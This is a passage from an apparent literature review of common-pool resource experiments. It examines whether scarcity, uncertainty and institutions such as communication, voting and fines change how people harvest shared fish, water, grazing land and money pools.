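The largest experiment suggests the opposite if care for the resource is measured by harvest. In *Management of common pool resources in a nation-wide experiment*, Tisserand, Hopfensitz and colleagues (2022) had 2,813 participants in eleven French cities play a one-shot game at the same time. The resource recovered at a rate of either 5 or 15 percent. People harvested less per head when it recovered slowly. When it recovered quickly, they harvested more but still less than the social optimum, and the resource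 survived better.

The review counts this as more cooperation under fast regrowth, which describes the outcome but not the amount people took. People took less when regrowth was slower, but not by enough to match the difference in regrowth. This may be partly because they didn't know how much they could sustainably take, since recommendations about sustainable harvests improved the results in the same experiment.

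The count of three omits a laboratory test by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov. In their model, even selfish players preserve the pool when it regrows above a certain rate. Before the game, they measured how willing each participant was to follow a rule at a cost to themselves. Groups preserved the pool only when regrowth was favourable and enough members were rule-followers. Self-interest predicts the failures under slow regrowth, so they are not evidence that scarcity made anyone less cooperative. The failures under fast regrowth are harder to explain by self-interest.

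All these experiments compare groups that had one growth rate throughout. In *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons*, Baggio, Freeman and colleagues (2019) changed the rate during play. Groups of four played six three-minute rounds, collecting tokens worth 2 cents each on a 20 by 20 grid. They could chat before each round. After the third round, the growth rate halved for some groups and doubled for others. Nobody told the groups about the change, and they had never known the original rate.

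The researchers recorded how long each group's grid was empty. They also expressed harvests as a percentage of the most a player could collect on average if the group cooperated fully. That maximum was 55 tokens per round with fast growth and about 36 with slow growth, so a slow-growth group doesn't score worse on this measure simply because there are fewer tokens to collect.

How well a group coped with the decline depended on its members' abilities. Baggio and colleagues used college admission test scores as a measure of general intelligence and a short story test as a measure of how well people understood others' intentions. Groups that scored high on both were less likely to exhaust the tokens when growth slowed, while groups that scored high on only one tended to put more pressure on the resource. When growth sped up, a group's success in the previous round was the only significant predictor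 of how long its tokens lasted.

The researchers' explanation is that a group can keep its old habits when conditions improve, but has to notice a decline and renegotiate its harvests. If they are right, much of the damage comes from groups continuing to harvest as they did before. But the analysis compares groups of different ability, and doesn't establish whether the average group became more or less restrained after the decline.

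### Uncertain pools and threatened losses

Outside the laboratory, a shortage often comes with doubt about how much is left. Experimenters can separate the two by keeping the average pool size the same and varying only what players know about it. One group may be told that the pool holds between 400 and 600 units, and another that it holds between 100 and 900. In all 16 such studies in the review, people harvested more when they were less certain of the pool's size. They also tended to overestimate the pool and expected others to request more. Nine of the 16 studies share an author, the psychologist Amnon Rapoport, so the 16 results are not independent of one another.

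Greater uncertainty can raise harvests even if players are no less restrained than before. Suppose five players each request an amount, and all of them get nothing if the total exceeds the pool. If they know that the pool is 500, an equal division gives them 100 each. Now suppose it could be anything from 100 to 900 with equal probability. If the other four request 600 in total, a player who requests $x$ has an expected payoff of

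$$x \cdot \frac{300 - x}{800},$$

which is highest at $x = 150$. Requests of 150 each are therefore a Nash equilibrium. The total is 750, and the group gets nothing more than four times out of five. It would do best with a total of 450. With the narrower range of 400 to 600, the same calculation gives 100 each, as with a known pool. So purely selfish players would also request more when the range is wide. To find out whether uncertainty reduces restraint, researchers have to compare requests with this moving benchmark and not only with each other.

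Uncertainty about regrowth seems to have the same effect, although only two studies have tested it. Roch and Samuelson (1997) kept the average growth rate at 25 percent but told some participants that it lay between 24 and 26 percent and others between 2 and 48 percent. Those given the wider range harvested more. When regrowth both slows and becomes less predictable, either change could therefore cause a rise in harvests.

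Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell (2025), in *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty*, studied uncertainty in a game where players could cause a shortage themselves. They analysed 83 pairs, who played for points and received no money. Some knew that the pool held 100 units, and others knew only that it held between 80 and 120. If a pair took half the pool or less, it refilled. If they took more, the remainder carried over to the next round, and if they took everything, the game ended.

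Players with a known pool harvested an average of 30 units each, and players with an uncertain pool harvested 39, up to and including the first round in which they together took more than half the pool. Both averages were above the 25 units each that would have let a pool of 100 refill. In later rounds, the averages fell to about 10 and 12, and the difference between the two conditions was no longer significant.

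Spencer and colleagues suggest that players may have cut back for moral reasons once they saw the damage, but arithmetic could account for most of the fall in harvests. If two players take 30 each from a pool of 100, they leave 40. If they keep taking 60 percent, their next harvest is 12 each, not far from the actual average of 10. The earlier average is also high partly by definition, because it includes the round in which the pair took too much.

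The later averages exclude pairs who never continued playing with a depleted pool, presumably because they had emptied it all at once. These were 5 of the 56 pairs with a known pool and 8 of the 27 with an uncertain one. Another measure still shows harm from uncertainty, since games with an uncertain pool ended sooner.

A threat to the resource itself more often leads people to harvest less, as it did in three of the five experiments on such threats in the review. In a request game by Blanco, Haller and Walker (2017), heavier harvesting raised the chance of a shock that destroyed 10, 50 or 90 percent of the value at stake, and groups requested less as the shock became more likely. This may not be restraint in the strict sense, because players who took less were also protecting their own earnings.

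Safarzynska (2017, 2018) found that players conserved more even when the shocks came regardless of what they did. The effect disappeared when groups could give part of their harvest to another group or when they could steal from another group.

In the other two experiments, groups risked losing the whole resource. Walker and Gardner (1992) set a safe range of harvests, above which the chance of losing the resource rose with the amount the group took. As with the reservoir described earlier, staying within the range was an equilibrium even for selfish players. Average harvests fell at first, but most groups failed to stay within the range and lost the resource. Müller and Vickers (1996) repeated the experiment and got the same result. In both cases, a researcher who looked only at the early harvests would have concluded that the threat of losing the resource worked.

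## What do fishers, farmers and herders do when the resource is scarce?

People who live from shared resources often take less when an experiment makes the resource scarce. In several games, however, they cut back by less than the resource had shrunk, and when it shrank very sharply they took more. Fishers in Thailand, who could talk to each other, mostly became more careful. Other studies compared communities that had lived with different degrees of scarcity for decades. In China, the drier villages were somewhat more cooperative. In Namibia, herders on poorer land were about as cooperative as others but more willing to harm each other.

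### A shortage that the group causes

Maldonado and Moreno-Sanchez (2016), in *Exacerbating the Tragedy of the Commons*, ran a game with 330 people from twelve fishing communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Participants sat back to back in groups of five, could not talk, and each chose a harvest of 1 to 8 units in every round. If the group took more than 20 units in total, the resource was scarce in the next round; otherwise it was abundant. The analysis covers the ten rounds that had no further rules. Participants earned about a day's wage on average for the whole game.

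Scarcity made fishing more expensive. Maldonado and Moreno-Sánchez (2009), in *Does Scarcity Exacerbate the Tragedy of the Commons?*, an earlier paper on 230 of the same participants, give the formula behind the payoffs. With their numbers, a player who harvests $x_i$ from a stock of $S$ earns

$$\pi_i = 100x_i - \frac{400\,x_i^2}{S} + 20\sum_{j=1}^{5}(8-x_j),$$

where $S$ is 80 under abundance and 40 under scarcity. The first two terms are the player's income from fishing and its cost, which doubles when the stock halves. The last term pays every player 20 points for each unit by which anyone in the group stays below the maximum of 8.

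An extra unit therefore earns the player 100 points, costs about $800x_i/S$ in fishing effort, and reduces the shared term by 20. A selfish player who thinks only of the current round stops when the gain equals the two losses, at $x_i = S/10$, which is 8 units under abundance and 4 under scarcity. The group does best if everyone takes 1 unit, the lowest harvest the rules allow.

When the resource was abundant, 86 percent of choices were below the selfish harvest of 8. When it was scarce, 43 percent were above the selfish harvest of 4, which reduced the players' own earnings as well as everyone else's. Maldonado and Moreno-Sanchez conclude that scarcity makes people less cooperative.

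In the 2009 sample, participants took an average of 5.04 units under abundance and 4.36 under scarcity. They cut back by only 13 percent, while a purely selfish player would have cut back by half. Under abundance they took 3 units less than that player would have, but under scarcity they took slightly more, so by this measure their restraint had disappeared.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody can take more than 8 units. Under abundance, every mistake therefore counts as restraint, while under scarcity a mistake can count as either restraint or overuse. Someone who ignored the stock and picked a number from 1 to 8 at random would have produced almost the same percentages.

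| | Participants | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance: below the selfish harvest | 86% | 87.5% |
| Scarcity: above the selfish harvest | 43% | 50% |
| Scarcity: below the selfish harvest | 43% | 37.5% |
| Scarcity: exactly the selfish harvest | 14% | 12.5% |

Participants who took a lot in one round tended to take a lot in the next, so they weren't guessing. But people who mostly kept to their habits when the benchmark fell from 8 to 4 would produce these figures even if they cared about each other as much as before.

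Some players greatly reduced their own earnings by overharvesting. By the formula, taking 5 units instead of 4 under scarcity reduces a player's earnings by only 10 points, but taking 8 reduces them by 160, and about one choice in eight in the 2009 sample was an 8. Plausible reasons for taking 8 are habit, confusion about the payoffs or a belief that the fish would soon be gone. A wish to beat the others doesn't explain it, because the shared term is the same for everyone. A player who wants to get ahead does best by taking 5, and one who takes 8 earns less than those who take 4.

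The restraint under abundance is ambiguous too, because the benchmark of 8 leaves out the effect on the next round. If the other four players take 4 units each, a player who takes 8 instead of 4 gains 80 points immediately. But this raises the group's total to 24, and the resulting scarcity reduces the player's earnings in the next round by 80 points. So even a selfish player with some foresight has little reason to take 8 before the last round.

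Because the groups caused their own scarcity, comparing scarce rounds with abundant ones also means comparing different groups. Suppose the members of one group always take 3 units each and the members of another always take 6, and both groups start with abundance. The first group never experiences scarcity, while the second experiences it in every round after the first. Over ten rounds, members take an average of 3.3 units under abundance and 6 under scarcity because every scarce round comes from the greedier group, although nobody has changed how much they take.

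In the real game, people reacted to scarcity by harvesting less, and this sorting probably hid part of their reaction. The sorting also made scarcity look worse for cooperation than it was. In the 2009 sample, people's restraint, as a percentage of the selfish harvest, was 46 points lower under scarcity. When Maldonado and Moreno-Sánchez controlled for the type of group, earlier harvests and personal characteristics, the difference shrank to about 6 points and was only weakly significant. In the 2016 analysis, players harvested more relative to the selfish benchmark after a scarce round, but were not significantly more likely to exceed it.

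These controls may remove too much. Group type is based on how often a group exceeded the selfish harvest, so controlling for it partly controls for the result itself. A cleaner test would compare groups that had just taken 20 units with groups that had just taken 21, because they are almost equally greedy but only the second group faces scarcity.

Some players also responded to how much their group harvested. Those who exceeded the selfish harvest in at least half of their scarce rounds took an average of 5.6 units in groups that overharvested and 4.8 in restrained groups. Those who never exceeded it took about 3.5 units in both kinds of group.

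Maldonado and Moreno-Sanchez recommend strict controls, such as areas closed to fishing, where a resource is under threat, and more participation by local users where it is abundant. That advice makes most sense if scarcity weakens people's willingness to cooperate. If people mainly failed to realise how far the best harvest had fallen, better information might reduce the need for strict controls.

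### A shortage that comes from outside

When experimenters impose the scarcity, greedy groups can't end up in it through their own choices. In the Colombian experiment by Blanco and colleagues, everyone played ten rounds before the pool changed. People harvested more after a strong reduction, whether the pool shrank in steps or shrank all at once and stayed small, and a fixed habit can't explain that increase. Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau (2015), in *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas*, also found less cooperation under scarcity in a forest game in Ethiopia.

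How quickly people responded depended on how far the resource fell. In *Does Water Scarcity Lead to Overuse?* (2011), a working paper on Colombian water users, participants took some time to reduce their harvests. *Framed field experiment on resource scarcity & extraction* (Pfaff, Vélez and colleagues, 2015) summarizes Blanco and colleagues as finding that people were slow to cut back when the pool was at a moderate level, but immediately took more when it fell to the lowest level.

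Self-interest may account for part of the grabbing, because a large enough cut to the pool can remove a selfish player's reason to conserve, as in the reservoir example. It is harder to explain why, after the experimenters restored the pool, people who had been through a reduction harvested more than people whose pool had never changed. Both groups had the same pool again, so the difference must come from what the first group had experienced.

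Pfaff and colleagues tested the effect of past scarcity directly, with 320 participants from a dry, rice-growing area of Colombia where farmers often quarrel over water. In each group, five players took turns drawing water from an imaginary canal, and each could take any amount of what was left. The canal held 20, 60 or 100 units, each worth 100 pesos. Every player also got 5 units of rain that nobody else could take. Nothing carried over between rounds, and players could not talk or find out who was in their group.

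Half the participants played four rounds with 20 units of water, then four with 60 and four with 100. The other half played the same rounds in the opposite order, and nobody knew in advance whether the supply would rise or fall. A selfish player takes all the water that arrives, however much it is, so scarcity doesn't change the selfish benchmark. Any water that the first four players leave is a gift to those downstream.

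The players at the top of the canal took all the water in roughly a fifth of the rounds. When the canal held less water, they took fewer units but a larger share.

The order of the rounds also mattered. When the canal held 100 units in the opening rounds, no water reached the fifth player 56 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent when it held 100 units at the end, after eight scarcer rounds. After adjusting for personal characteristics, Pfaff and colleagues estimate that the first player's share of the 100 units was 14 percentage points larger after scarcity, though this estimate is only weakly significant. The next three players took 18 points more of the water that reached them, and they also took more when the players above them had taken more.

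Players may just have learned over time to take more, since the rounds with 100 units came first in one order and last in the other. Pfaff and colleagues point out that harvests did not rise over time in the rounds with 20 units. This is only partial evidence against learning, because people who already take most of a small supply cannot take much more. The rounds with 60 units are a better test because they came in the middle in both orders. In those rounds, the second to fourth players took about 9 points more if they had started with scarcity. The estimated effect for the first player was also positive, but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

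Being used to 20 units did not make people satisfied sooner when 100 arrived. Pfaff and colleagues suggest that players who had left little for others during the shortage justified it by deciding that those others mattered less, and that this attitude lasted after the shortage ended. They acknowledge that the experiment can't confirm this explanation. Past scarcity doesn't always have such an effect. Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026) studied shared groundwater irrigation in South Asia and found that farmers' harvests tended to stay about the same, responding little to earlier scarcity or to what their peers did.

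Scarcity can also change how people share. Pfaff and colleagues describe an experiment in Tanzania by D'Exelle and colleagues (2009), in which upstream and downstream users divided irrigation water and a crop needed a minimum amount. When water was scarce, upstream users took more on average, and users were more likely to take turns receiving enough for a crop, but an equal split remained the most common choice. Taking turns is fair and still produces a harvest when half the water is too little to grow a crop, whereas an equal split wastes the water.

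The Thai fishers studied by Lindahl and colleagues responded more cautiously than most of the Colombian participants. The 328 fishers played in 82 groups of four and could talk at any time. After up to six rounds with normal regrowth, the researchers reset the pool to 50 fish. Regrowth then stayed normal for 26 groups, slowed moderately for 24 and severely for 32.

The first round after this change is the most informative because every group had the same pool, unaffected by earlier harvests. Fishers who knew that regrowth had slowed left more fish in the water. In communities with other sources of income, groups left about 35 of the 50 fish, compared with 29 where regrowth was normal. In communities that depended on fishing, the number rose only from about 33 to 34.5, but the difference between the two kinds of community was not statistically significant.

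From the second round on, the groups could tell how severe the change was. The table shows the average number of fish they left after each harvest, calculated from Lindahl and colleagues' regression.

| | Normal regrowth | Moderate scarcity | Severe scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities with other income | 18.0 | 22.2 | 20.1 |
| Communities dependent on fishing | 23.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |

In three of the four scarce conditions, groups left about as many fish as groups with normal regrowth did, or more. Slower regrowth would have left fewer fish if they had harvested as before, so they had probably reduced their harvests. Under moderate scarcity in communities that depended on fishing, groups left fewer fish. Lindahl and colleagues describe these groups as fishing more aggressively, but they could also have harvested as before while fewer fish grew back.

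Lindahl and colleagues suggest that fishers with no other income have a greater need to keep fishing but also lose more if the stock collapses. These two motives could explain almost any result unless one knows in advance which will be stronger, and the researchers had not predicted that severe scarcity would lead to more care than moderate scarcity. That result comes from only 12 groups. Until someone repeats it, the more cautious conclusion is that scarcity had no significant overall effect on the stock.

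Blanco and colleagues saw the worst behaviour after the deepest cuts. The Thai results may differ because the fishers were free to talk. They may also differ because the scarcity was of another kind. The Thai groups began with as many fish as before and could protect them by catching less, while the Colombian groups had already lost much of their pool.

### Years of scarcity

A round of scarcity in a game lasts a few minutes, but people who live with scarcity for years have time to make rules, maintain canals together or develop grudges. Some may also leave, and those who stay may differ from the original population. Researchers therefore look for places where scarcity is largely unrelated to how cooperative the inhabitants were to begin with.

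Nie and Yang (2018), in *Resource Scarcity and Cooperation*, studied villages in Gansu, in north-western China. When the authorities planned a reservoir and new canals in 1966, each village reported how much land it irrigated. Villages that reported more land received larger water quotas but also had to do more of the building work. These quotas have hardly changed since, and the driest villages now have about twice as much farmland per unit of quota as the wettest.

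In 2016, 312 men from 26 of these villages played five rounds of a public goods game, which measures willingness to give to a group, not restraint in harvesting. In groups of three, each man divided 10 yuan between himself and a group account. Each yuan in the account paid 0.5 yuan to each of the three men, so a man who contributed a yuan lost half of it and the other two gained half a yuan each.

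Men from drier villages contributed more. An increase of one standard deviation in village scarcity was associated with contributions about 7 percent higher on average and 9 percent higher in the first round. Farmers in drier villages also reported less dumping of rubbish in the canals and rated the small canals they maintained themselves as in better condition.

Nie and Yang's explanation is that a dirty or leaking canal harms farmers more when water is short, so villagers have more reason to maintain it together, and the habit of cooperating carries over to other situations. Consistent with this, scarcity and giving were more strongly related among men who were at least 16 in 1981, when a land reform ended collective farming. These men therefore had more experience of working together.

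Nie and Yang found that people in the wetter villages were less generous, the opposite of what we would expect if cooperative villages had volunteered for more building work in 1966 and received more water in return. Geography is a more serious problem, because the drier villages tend to be at lower elevations, where it is warmer and rains less. When Nie and Yang adjusted for elevation, the relation between water scarcity and average contributions weakened and was no longer statistically significant, though the relation with first-round contributions remained borderline.

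The quota system also removed much of what makes a shared resource difficult to manage. One village could not easily take another's water, and heavy use in one year did not reduce the supply in the next. Farmers had a reason to work together but were not competing for a common pool. Nie and Yang describe the scarcity as moderate and warn that the relation may not hold where water is very scarce. They cite other irrigation research in which collective action was easier at moderate scarcity than when water was very scarce or plentiful.

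Grazing land is closer to a shared pool that people can compete to use first. *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013) compared 120 livestock herders from two areas of communal land in southern Namibia with about the same population density. In a typical season, one area produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare and the other produced less than 100.

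The herders played a single round of nearly the same public goods game as the Chinese farmers, in groups of three, with 10 Namibian dollars each and the same rate of return. Those from the poorer area contributed an average of 4.73 dollars and those from the better area 4.45, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction, even one as large as the 7 percent in China. But it found no sign that living with scarcity had seriously damaged people's willingness to cooperate.

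### Scarcity and hostility

Prediger and colleagues also let the herders harm each other. In a game called "joy of destruction", two anonymous partners each received 10 dollars, and each could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 dollars of the other's money. Destroying money brought no material gain, and because the partners played once and decided at the same time, it could not serve as retaliation or as a warning.

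In the poorer area, 40 percent of the herders (24 people) destroyed their partner's money, compared with 23 percent (14 people) in the better area. This is strong evidence that some herders were not simply pursuing their own income, but the difference between the areas is based on small numbers. It was significant in a test that considered only whether destruction was higher in the poorer area, and it persisted when the researchers accounted for herd size and other characteristics.

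Fear explains much of the destruction but not the difference between the areas. Of the herders who expected their partner to destroy their money, 81 percent destroyed the partner's. Doing so couldn't protect their own money, but it did prevent them from ending up with less than the partner. The reported percentages imply that about a quarter of the herders in each area expected their partner to destroy their money, so those in the poorer area were no more suspicious. But they were more likely to destroy money, both when they expected their partner to do so (93 against 69 percent) and when they didn't (22 against 7 percent).

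The same people could be both spiteful and cooperative. Those who destroyed money tended to contribute somewhat more in the public goods game. Prediger and colleagues suggest that herders cooperated when everyone could gain from it, but worried about falling behind when there was nothing to gain. If so, low cooperation and high hostility are separate outcomes, and researchers can't infer one from the other.

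Several facts support scarcity as the cause. The researchers attribute the difference in plant growth to the soil rather than overgrazing. The herders in both areas belonged to the same ethnic group, spoke the same language and shared a religion, and few people had moved between places. But the study compares only two areas, so any other difference between them could be responsible. For example, 67 percent of livestock owners in the better area kept cattle, compared with 12 percent in the poorer one. The experiments also took place at the end of the dry season, when pasture was scarcest, so the result may reflect the hardship of those months as well as a lifetime of scarcity.

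Outside the laboratory, people who harm others during a shortage often have something to gain. Prediger and colleagues describe research by Miguel (2005) on rural Tanzania, where murders of elderly women increased after droughts and floods ruined the crops. The victims came mostly from poor households, and their killers, usually relatives, accused them of witchcraft. Extreme weather hits cooperative and uncooperative villages alike, so studying its effects is a better test of cause and effect than comparing two regions. But killing these women also left more food for the rest of the household, so the murders do not prove that scarcity creates a wish to harm for its own sake.

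Destruction also had a material purpose in the student experiment by De Luca and colleagues, because forcing a split of the pool gave a player a private stock. The Namibian herders who destroyed money gained, at most, a better position relative to their partner.

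## Do communication and sanctions change the effect of scarcity on people?

Communication improves how people manage a shared resource in almost every experiment that allows it, and rules that users choose for themselves usually do too. Fines are less reliable. Few experiments have varied both scarcity and an institution, and their results show no common pattern. Elections raised cooperation among Ethiopian forest users whether or not trees were scarce. A vote to close off the pool helped most when the pool was large. Chilean students broke a quota more often as their needs grew, despite a weak fine.

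### Talk and fines at ordinary resource levels

In the investment game described earlier, Ostrom and colleagues tested talk alone, fines alone, and a single discussion followed by repeated chances to fine. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports the results as a percentage of the most a group could gain from the shared resource beyond what it would earn from the safe alternative. In the lake example, a group would score 100 percent if everyone fished for 5 hours, 64 percent at the Nash equilibrium of 8 hours each, and zero if everyone fished for all 10 hours.

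| | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | Close to 100% | 62% |
| Fines alone | Not tested | 39%, with the gain lost after costs |
| One discussion, then fines | Not tested | 85%, or 69% after costs |

Self-interested players would each put 8 tokens into the resource whether they had 10 or 25. But when players had 25, groups had more to put in and overused the same resource more.

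In the experiments with repeated talk, groups played ten silent rounds and then met face to face before each further round. Participants made their decisions in private and afterwards learned the group's total, but not who had taken what. With 10 tokens, they broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions. With 25 tokens, the temptation was greater and they did so in 13 percent of decisions. Although participants couldn't identify who had cheated, Ostrom and colleagues recorded complaints such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", which often got the offender to keep to the agreement again.

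In the experiments with fines alone, participants could see what each person had taken and pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. A selfish player would never do this, because the person who fines pays the whole fee while everyone shares the benefit of better behaviour. Participants paid anyway, and fined more when the fee was lower. They mostly fined heavy users, but some of those who had been fined retaliated by fining light users, whom they suspected of fining them. Fees and fines used up everything the groups had gained.

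Ostrom and colleagues then invited back experienced participants and let them decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how much each person should harvest. Four of the six groups agreed on a set of rules. These groups earned 93 percent of the maximum and broke their agreements only 4 percent of the time. The two groups that didn't agree earned 56 percent. This comparison probably overstates the value of the rules, because groups that can agree on rules may also be better at cooperating without them.

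### Results from the wider literature

In the review of 123 experiments mentioned earlier, communication improved the outcome in all 24 laboratory experiments that studied it. Electing a leader or central authority helped in all three experiments that tried it. Quotas chosen by the group reduced overharvesting in all five studies that allow a clear conclusion, but getting people to adopt them was difficult in four of nine studies. In one of these, Vélez and colleagues (2012) found that 80 percent of Colombian fishers didn't vote for enforcement strict enough to deter overharvesting.

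The reviewers also rate punishment by an outside authority as very effective, because it worked in all three experiments in that category. But the three used quite different penalties, and some, such as a fine for whoever requests the most, have few real-life parallels. In the experiment by Bell and colleagues (1989), players could also steal from each other. A higher chance of punishment for overharvesting reduced overharvesting but increased theft.

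Quotas that an authority sets and enforces with occasional inspections and small fines are closer to what governments do. The reviewers count studies of these quotas separately. Only two of the six found a clear benefit, and in the other four the benefit did not last. Combining the two categories would make outside enforcement look much less dependable.

Punishment by other players has the worst record, with substantial gains in only one of seven studies. The reviewers judged it by what groups earned after paying for the punishment, whereas they judged most other institutions by how much people harvested. In at least two of the seven studies, fines from other players made people more restrained, but the improvement was worth less than it cost. Fining is expensive, and without a prior agreement, people may disagree about who deserves it.

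### Why words can work without enforcement

Game theorists call an unenforced agreement "cheap talk" and expect it to change nothing in a game with a known last round. That expectation is reasonable only in some games. In the request game, players who agree on a division that exactly uses up the pool have no reason to break the agreement, so talk is enough to solve their problem.

In the lake example, an agreement to fish less is harder to sustain, because anyone who breaks it gains. Ostrom gives several reasons why such agreements hold anyway. Discussion helps people work out the best joint harvest, which many don't know at the start. Most people keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it. They are also more willing to limit their harvest if they expect others to do the same, and a promise gives them reason to expect it. Most people also dislike being scolded, even anonymously.

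The effect of a single discussion fades fairly quickly. Repeated talk lets a group restate the agreement, respond to cheating and adjust the plan. In experiments by Janssen and colleagues (2010), groups that had already talked continued to cooperate for some time after they could no longer communicate, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on members being able to scold cheaters.

Scarcity can make a problem harder to solve by talking. In the reservoir example, when the safe amount was 40 units, users only had to agree to conserve and believe each other. When it fell to 20, a user gained 35 units more by emptying the reservoir than by conserving. Users would then keep an agreement only out of conscience or because the expected penalty for breaking it was more than 35. If inspectors caught only one offender in five, the fine would have to exceed 175 units, which is more than the whole reservoir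 holds.

Much of the evidence on communication under scarcity is indirect. In Müller and Vickers (1996), groups usually destroyed a resource that overharvesting could wipe out, but they did better when they could talk. The Thai fishers who responded cautiously to slower regrowth could also talk, but the study had no comparison group that couldn't.

The experiments with 10 and 25 tokens come closer to a test. The pool was no smaller with 25 tokens, but the group could harvest much more relative to the pool's size. Talk raised earnings by about 63 percentage points with 10 tokens and 65 with 25, so earnings in the two conditions still differed by roughly 40 points. However, talk had brought the 10-token groups close to the maximum, so it could not have raised their earnings much further.

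### How to tell whether an institution offsets scarcity

An institution such as communication or sanctions can make people more cooperative under scarcity without changing the effect of scarcity, if it helps just as much when resources are plentiful. To test whether it changes that effect, researchers need four groups: scarce and plentiful resources, each with and without the institution. If the institution increases cooperation more in one resource condition than in the other, the effect of scarcity depends on whether the institution is present, which is called a statistical interaction.

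In *Does the Paradox of Plenty Exist*, Leibbrandt and Lynham (2017) tested 258 people in groups of three. Each group had a pool of either 20 or 100 dollars, and any member could request all of it. The pool did not regrow. After each round, up to a fifth of the original amount moved into a protected account, where it increased by half and was eventually shared equally. A group that never touched its pool would finish after five rounds with 50 percent more than it started with. A selfish player would request everything in the first round, whatever the size of the pool.

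In some groups, members voted before each round on how much of the pool to close off, from nothing to all of it, and the software enforced the median vote. The table shows how much each kind of group increased its money on average.

| | No vote | Vote | Effect of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of $20 | 7.2% | 31.8% | +24.6 points |
| Pool of $100 | 1.5% | 40.2% | +38.7 points |
| Effect of the larger pool | −5.7 points | +8.4 points | Interaction: 14.1 points |

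Groups with the small pool did better than groups with the larger pool when there was no vote, but worse when there was one, so the first two numbers in the bottom row have opposite signs. The 14-point interaction between voting and pool size was statistically significant, but the 8.4-point difference between small-pool and larger-pool groups that voted was not. The safest reading is that the vote removed the advantage of a small pool and may have reversed it.

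Leibbrandt and Lynham also report the effect as a ratio. The vote multiplied growth by 26.8 in rich groups and by 4.4 in poor ones. By that measure, the vote looks six times as effective in rich groups, mostly because their growth without it was close to zero. In percentage points, it was about 1.6 times as effective.

Without a vote, people requested an average of 37 percent of the small pool in the first round and 68 percent of the large one, which runs against the usual worry that scarcity makes people less cooperative. Leibbrandt and Lynham suggest that people cooperate less when it costs them more, and giving up 100 dollars costs more than giving up 20. Nobody in this experiment depended on the pool or had a need that it failed to meet. The small pool was scarce only in that it offered less money to win, so the experiment is better evidence about how people respond to temptation than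 about how they respond to hardship.

The vote worked mainly by putting the money out of reach. In groups that left part of the pool open, members took about two thirds of the open part in the first round, whether the pool was large or small. Large pools survived longer because more people voted to close them. In the first round, 73 percent voted to close the large pool completely, compared with 52 percent for the small one.

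Voting was free, but people with a small pool had less to gain from preserving it. Preserving a pool of 20 dollars left each member with 10 dollars instead of the 6.67 they would have got by splitting it immediately, a gain of 3.33 dollars. With a pool of 100 dollars, the gain was almost 17 dollars each. Leibbrandt and Lynham suggest that some people with a small pool may have left it open out of curiosity about what the others would do.

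A pool that is running out seems to have the opposite effect, making people more willing to accept rules. Messick and colleagues (1983) found that participants were much more willing to hand control to a leader when their group was overusing and depleting the pool. In an experiment by Silva and colleagues (2021), groups voted for quotas after two rounds of decline. People see that they need a rule when the pool is falling, but if it has always been small, they may only conclude that little is at stake. Communities that depend on a shrinking fishery are more like the groups in these two experiments than like people dividing 20 dollars.

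### Sanctions that replace people's own restraint

A rule can also weaken the restraint that people showed without it, which economists call crowding out. For example, someone who held back out of concern for the others may start to see the rule as the only limit and harvest as much as it allows.

Leibbrandt and Lynham found signs of crowding out in small pools. People who had no vote requested 37 percent of the pool in the first round, while people whose group had voted and left part of it open took 65 percent of the open part. In large pools, both figures were about 68 percent. However, only 7 of the 16 groups left part of a small pool open. In those groups a majority had not wanted full protection, and people who voted for less protection also tended to take more. Some of the apparent crowding out may therefore come from comparing greedier people with average ones.

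Gatiso and colleagues found crowding out under the opposite condition. Sanctions reduced Ethiopian forest users' own motivation to cooperate when trees were abundant, but not when they were scarce.

These findings are easier to reconcile given how much people were already cooperating in each condition. The Ethiopian forest users cooperated more under abundance, when they seemed more likely to establish a norm of reciprocity, while Leibbrandt and Lynham's participants cooperated more when the pool was small. In both experiments, the rule displaced voluntary restraint in the condition where it was already common. Leibbrandt and Lynham explain their own results this way, and the explanation fits the Ethiopian results too. If it is correct, sanctions are less likely to crowd out voluntary restraint when scarcity has already reduced cooperation. They may still work poorly, because people who have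 stopped holding back voluntarily may need a much larger penalty.

In Ethiopia, elections raised cooperation under both scarcity and abundance, and under scarcity they were far more effective than imposed sanctions. Gatiso and colleagues attribute this to the legitimacy that an election confers. If the gain was about the same in both conditions, elections offset some of the damage from scarcity without changing the effect of scarcity. A forest community with a legitimate authority would then cooperate more than one without, but it would still cooperate less when trees were scarce than when they were abundant.

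Weak penalties may be worse than none. The two economists who studied voting later ran an experiment that gave participants individual quotas, with a 0, 10 or 50 percent chance of a penalty for exceeding them. The quotas had more effect when there was no monitoring, or when the chance of a penalty was high enough to deter people, than when it was 10 percent. A small, unlikely fine seems to have weakened people's sense of obligation without giving them a good financial reason to comply.

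### A quota that doesn't cover people's needs

In most of these experiments, people who took less of the resource simply earned less than they could have. Molina Monje (2026), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Rule Compliance under Resource Scarcity*, gave 321 Chilean students a need that they often could not meet within the rules. In each of 15 rounds, two students shared 24 units, with a quota of 12 each. Each student's need varied from 11 to 15 units in the first five rounds and from 12 to 20 in the rest. Students started with 10,000 pesos each, about 10 dollars, and lost 100 pesos for every unit of unmet need.

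Both students decided how much they would take if they went first, and the software then chose the order at random. The second student got whatever was left. A student who went first had a 20 percent chance of inspection and, if caught, paid 50 pesos for each unit over the quota. Taking an extra unit to meet a need therefore saved 100 pesos and cost an average of 10 pesos in fines. Only a fine of more than 500 pesos per unit would have deterred a purely selfish student.

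Students broke the quota in about two thirds of their decisions. Each additional unit of need above the quota made them about 8.5 percentage points more likely to break it. They also became slightly more likely to break it as unmet needs from earlier rounds accumulated. When they broke it, they took about three quarters of a unit more for each extra unit they needed.

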